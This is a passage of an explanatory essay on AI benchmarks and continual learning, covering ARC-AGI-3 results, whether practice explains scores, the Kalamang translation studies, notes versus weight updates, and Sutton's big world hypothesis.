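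The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, intentionally or not. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of bare numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in ARC tasks, although nobody had mentioned ARC or colours. Practice can also enable a model to solve some of the tasks without much other knowledge. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

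ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder. It has only 25 public games against 110 private ones, which are more difficult and deliberately different. But developers have known the format since March 2026, and they can invent games of their own. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months could come from better learning, from practice at this type of game or from both. (The human testers had presumably had some practice as well, since most adults have played a video game.)

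Progress on other tasks suggests that practice isn't the whole explanation. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, including on tasks for which it had no specific training. This is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show how fast the model learns. A more direct check would keep the demands of ARC-AGI-3 but change its form, for instance by having a model operate an unlabelled machine through typed commands, with no grid or levels. If the model did about as well as on ARC-AGI-3, practice on grid games could hardly be the reason.

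### From a small game to a profession

A model that passes ARC-AGI-3 can explore an unfamiliar world, work out its rules and goal, and plan. But these worlds are simple. A person can finish one in about 20 minutes, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and it is clear when the player has won. In medicine, a patient may recover despite the treatment, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years. A doctor also has to learn an enormous number of facts, which ARC-AGI-3 is designed not to require.

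Working out a goal is also different outside a game. A game has a single goal, and the player can test a guess about it by trying to win, while a user may have several goals and not mention the most important one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. The same model scored 100% on games with unstated goals, though the finding about users is one reviewer's judgment.

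Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raises a related objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), responding to OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's claim that the model is AGI. Marcus was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games. Its notes recorded the position of each object and the exact effect of each control, in a shorthand it had made up. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. He made that prediction on the day ARC Prize published Astra's results, so it was a guess rather than a finding.

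ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, also declines to call Astra an AGI, though it describes the system as meaningful progress towards generalisation. The foundation had already warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as covering any skill that people can learn, and a test built on one type of game can't show that a system meets that definition.

According to Faisal, the next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The ability to invent seems well worth measuring, but the argument from experts doesn't depend on it, since the doctor could learn physics without discovering anything new in it.

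Studying a subject from a book is closer to what she would be doing. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They gave the models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and a person studied the same materials. Their scale runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the letters of a translation match those of a correct one:

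| | Best model, 2023 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang into English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English into Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

By early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in the whole book at once, and it translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did.

Seth Aycock and colleagues then separated the book's explanations of grammar from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. The models they tested had apparently learned the language from pairs of sentences and made little use of the rules, whereas a student who reads that an adjective follows its noun can apply the rule straight away. All these models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

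The design is still good, because the learner starts with almost no prior knowledge of the subject and a person has the same materials. A medical version could use an invented family of diseases, with its own textbook and simulated patients. The book would have to be long, because medicine is a much larger domain than a language, which is itself much larger than a game.

### Where an AI system can learn

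The person who studied Kalamang presumably still remembered some of it the following week, but the models retained nothing they had learned once the conversation ended. The text of the conversation, including the grammar book, had affected their answers without changing their weights.

An AI system can keep what it learns for longer by writing notes or building tools. In one advanced setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it wrote a set of programs for each game. For the maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what it saw. If the files are kept, a later conversation can start from them.

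*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that relies heavily on such files. The system tests ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It uses a freely available model and a single graphics processor. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

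The remaining option is to change the weights. A developer does this in an ordinary training run, but a system can also do it during a test. In the 2024 ARC competition, *test-time training* helped raise the best score on the first version's private puzzles to 53.5%. Before answering a puzzle, the system trained briefly on that puzzle's examples, often with rotated or recoloured copies as extra training data. A system may discard the new weights before the next puzzle, so the change could be as short-lived as a conversation.

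Whether a system stores what it learns in files or in weights is separate from how long the learning lasts. Continual learning requires lasting improvement, which either could provide in principle. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage because they judged that it lacked such improvement.

Much of the work in 2026 was on conversations and files. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, with the same retained reasoning and compaction that it tried on ARC-AGI-3. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 ARC Prize for best paper with a system that keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code.

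### Frozen weights and lasting learning

GPT-6.2 Astra's weights were fixed while it played ARC-AGI-3, yet it became good at games it had never seen. Current models can therefore acquire new skills without any change to their weights. This contradicts the first premise of an argument some researchers make, that a model with fixed weights has a fixed set of skills, however large, and so can never have general intelligence, which they define as the ability to keep acquiring new ones.

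A better version of the argument is about how much a system can learn in this way. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. They argue that for many problems the world is vastly larger than any agent in it, so the agent can't learn everything it will need in advance. It has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in, and may have to give up knowledge it no longer uses. For example, a doctor who moves from a city hospital to a fishing village needs to get better at treating hook injuries and can forget the city's referral system. If the hypothesis is right, a larger model with more training will still encounter things its developers didn't anticipate, and a system that adapts to its surroundings will have an advantage.

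Sutton wants to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, with no separate training phase. Standard methods do this badly because a neural network that trains on a new task tends to forget old ones, and it can also become worse at learning. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two types of picture apart. In one case accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler network. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units. Their networks were far smaller than modern language models, so it isn't clear how well this would work at that scale.

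One reply to Sutton is that notes can do the same job. In theory, a fixed mechanism with enough paper can carry out any computation, but this argument, like Hassabis's claim about the brain, leaves out how long the work would take.

In practice a system can't process all its notes at once. A medical textbook of 1,000 pages, at 500 words a page, runs to roughly 670,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), nearly four times the 175,000 that OpenAI allowed in its version of ARC-AGI-3. Some models can take in more, but a medical library is much longer than one book. The system therefore has to look things up, which requires recognising that something in the notes is relevant. Without a hint, most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to connect the fortress with the tumour. Unlike people, a computer can search its notes before every decision, but a search for "tumour" won't find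 a story about a fortress that never mentions tumours.

Some skills are also hard to write down. In 2025 Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, gave the example of teaching the saxophone. Each student gets one attempt. When she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never held the instrument and tries to play after reading them. No set of instructions would be good enough. The example is persuasive for these students, but an AI system that can already play many instruments needs much shorter notes to take up another. How much a model can learn from notes depends on how much it already knows about related skills, just as a page about radioactive decay was enough for the doctor because she already knew about drugs.

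The other reply is that developers can retrain their models often. If a system works in a hospital for a month and its developer then trains the next version on the records, the lessons end up in the weights. Every copy of the model gets them, whereas each new doctor has to learn from the beginning. But a monthly update is too slow for a ward that changed its procedures this morning, and patients' records may be too private to use in a model that other hospitals share. The developer also chooses what to train the model on, so it deserves some of the credit for the learning.

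A long trial at work could show whether notes and retraining are good enough. A hospital would give an AI system and a newly hired person the same unfamiliar administrative job for six months, and score both every week on cases neither had seen. At the end, it would score a fresh copy of the original model with and without the system's notes. If the copy did as well without the notes as with them, the notes had added nothing. If the system levelled off after a week while the person was still improving in the sixth month, its notes and retraining were not doing what lasting learning does for people. If both improved at a similar pace, it would matter little to the hospital whether the system kept what it had learned in its notes or in the retrained model.
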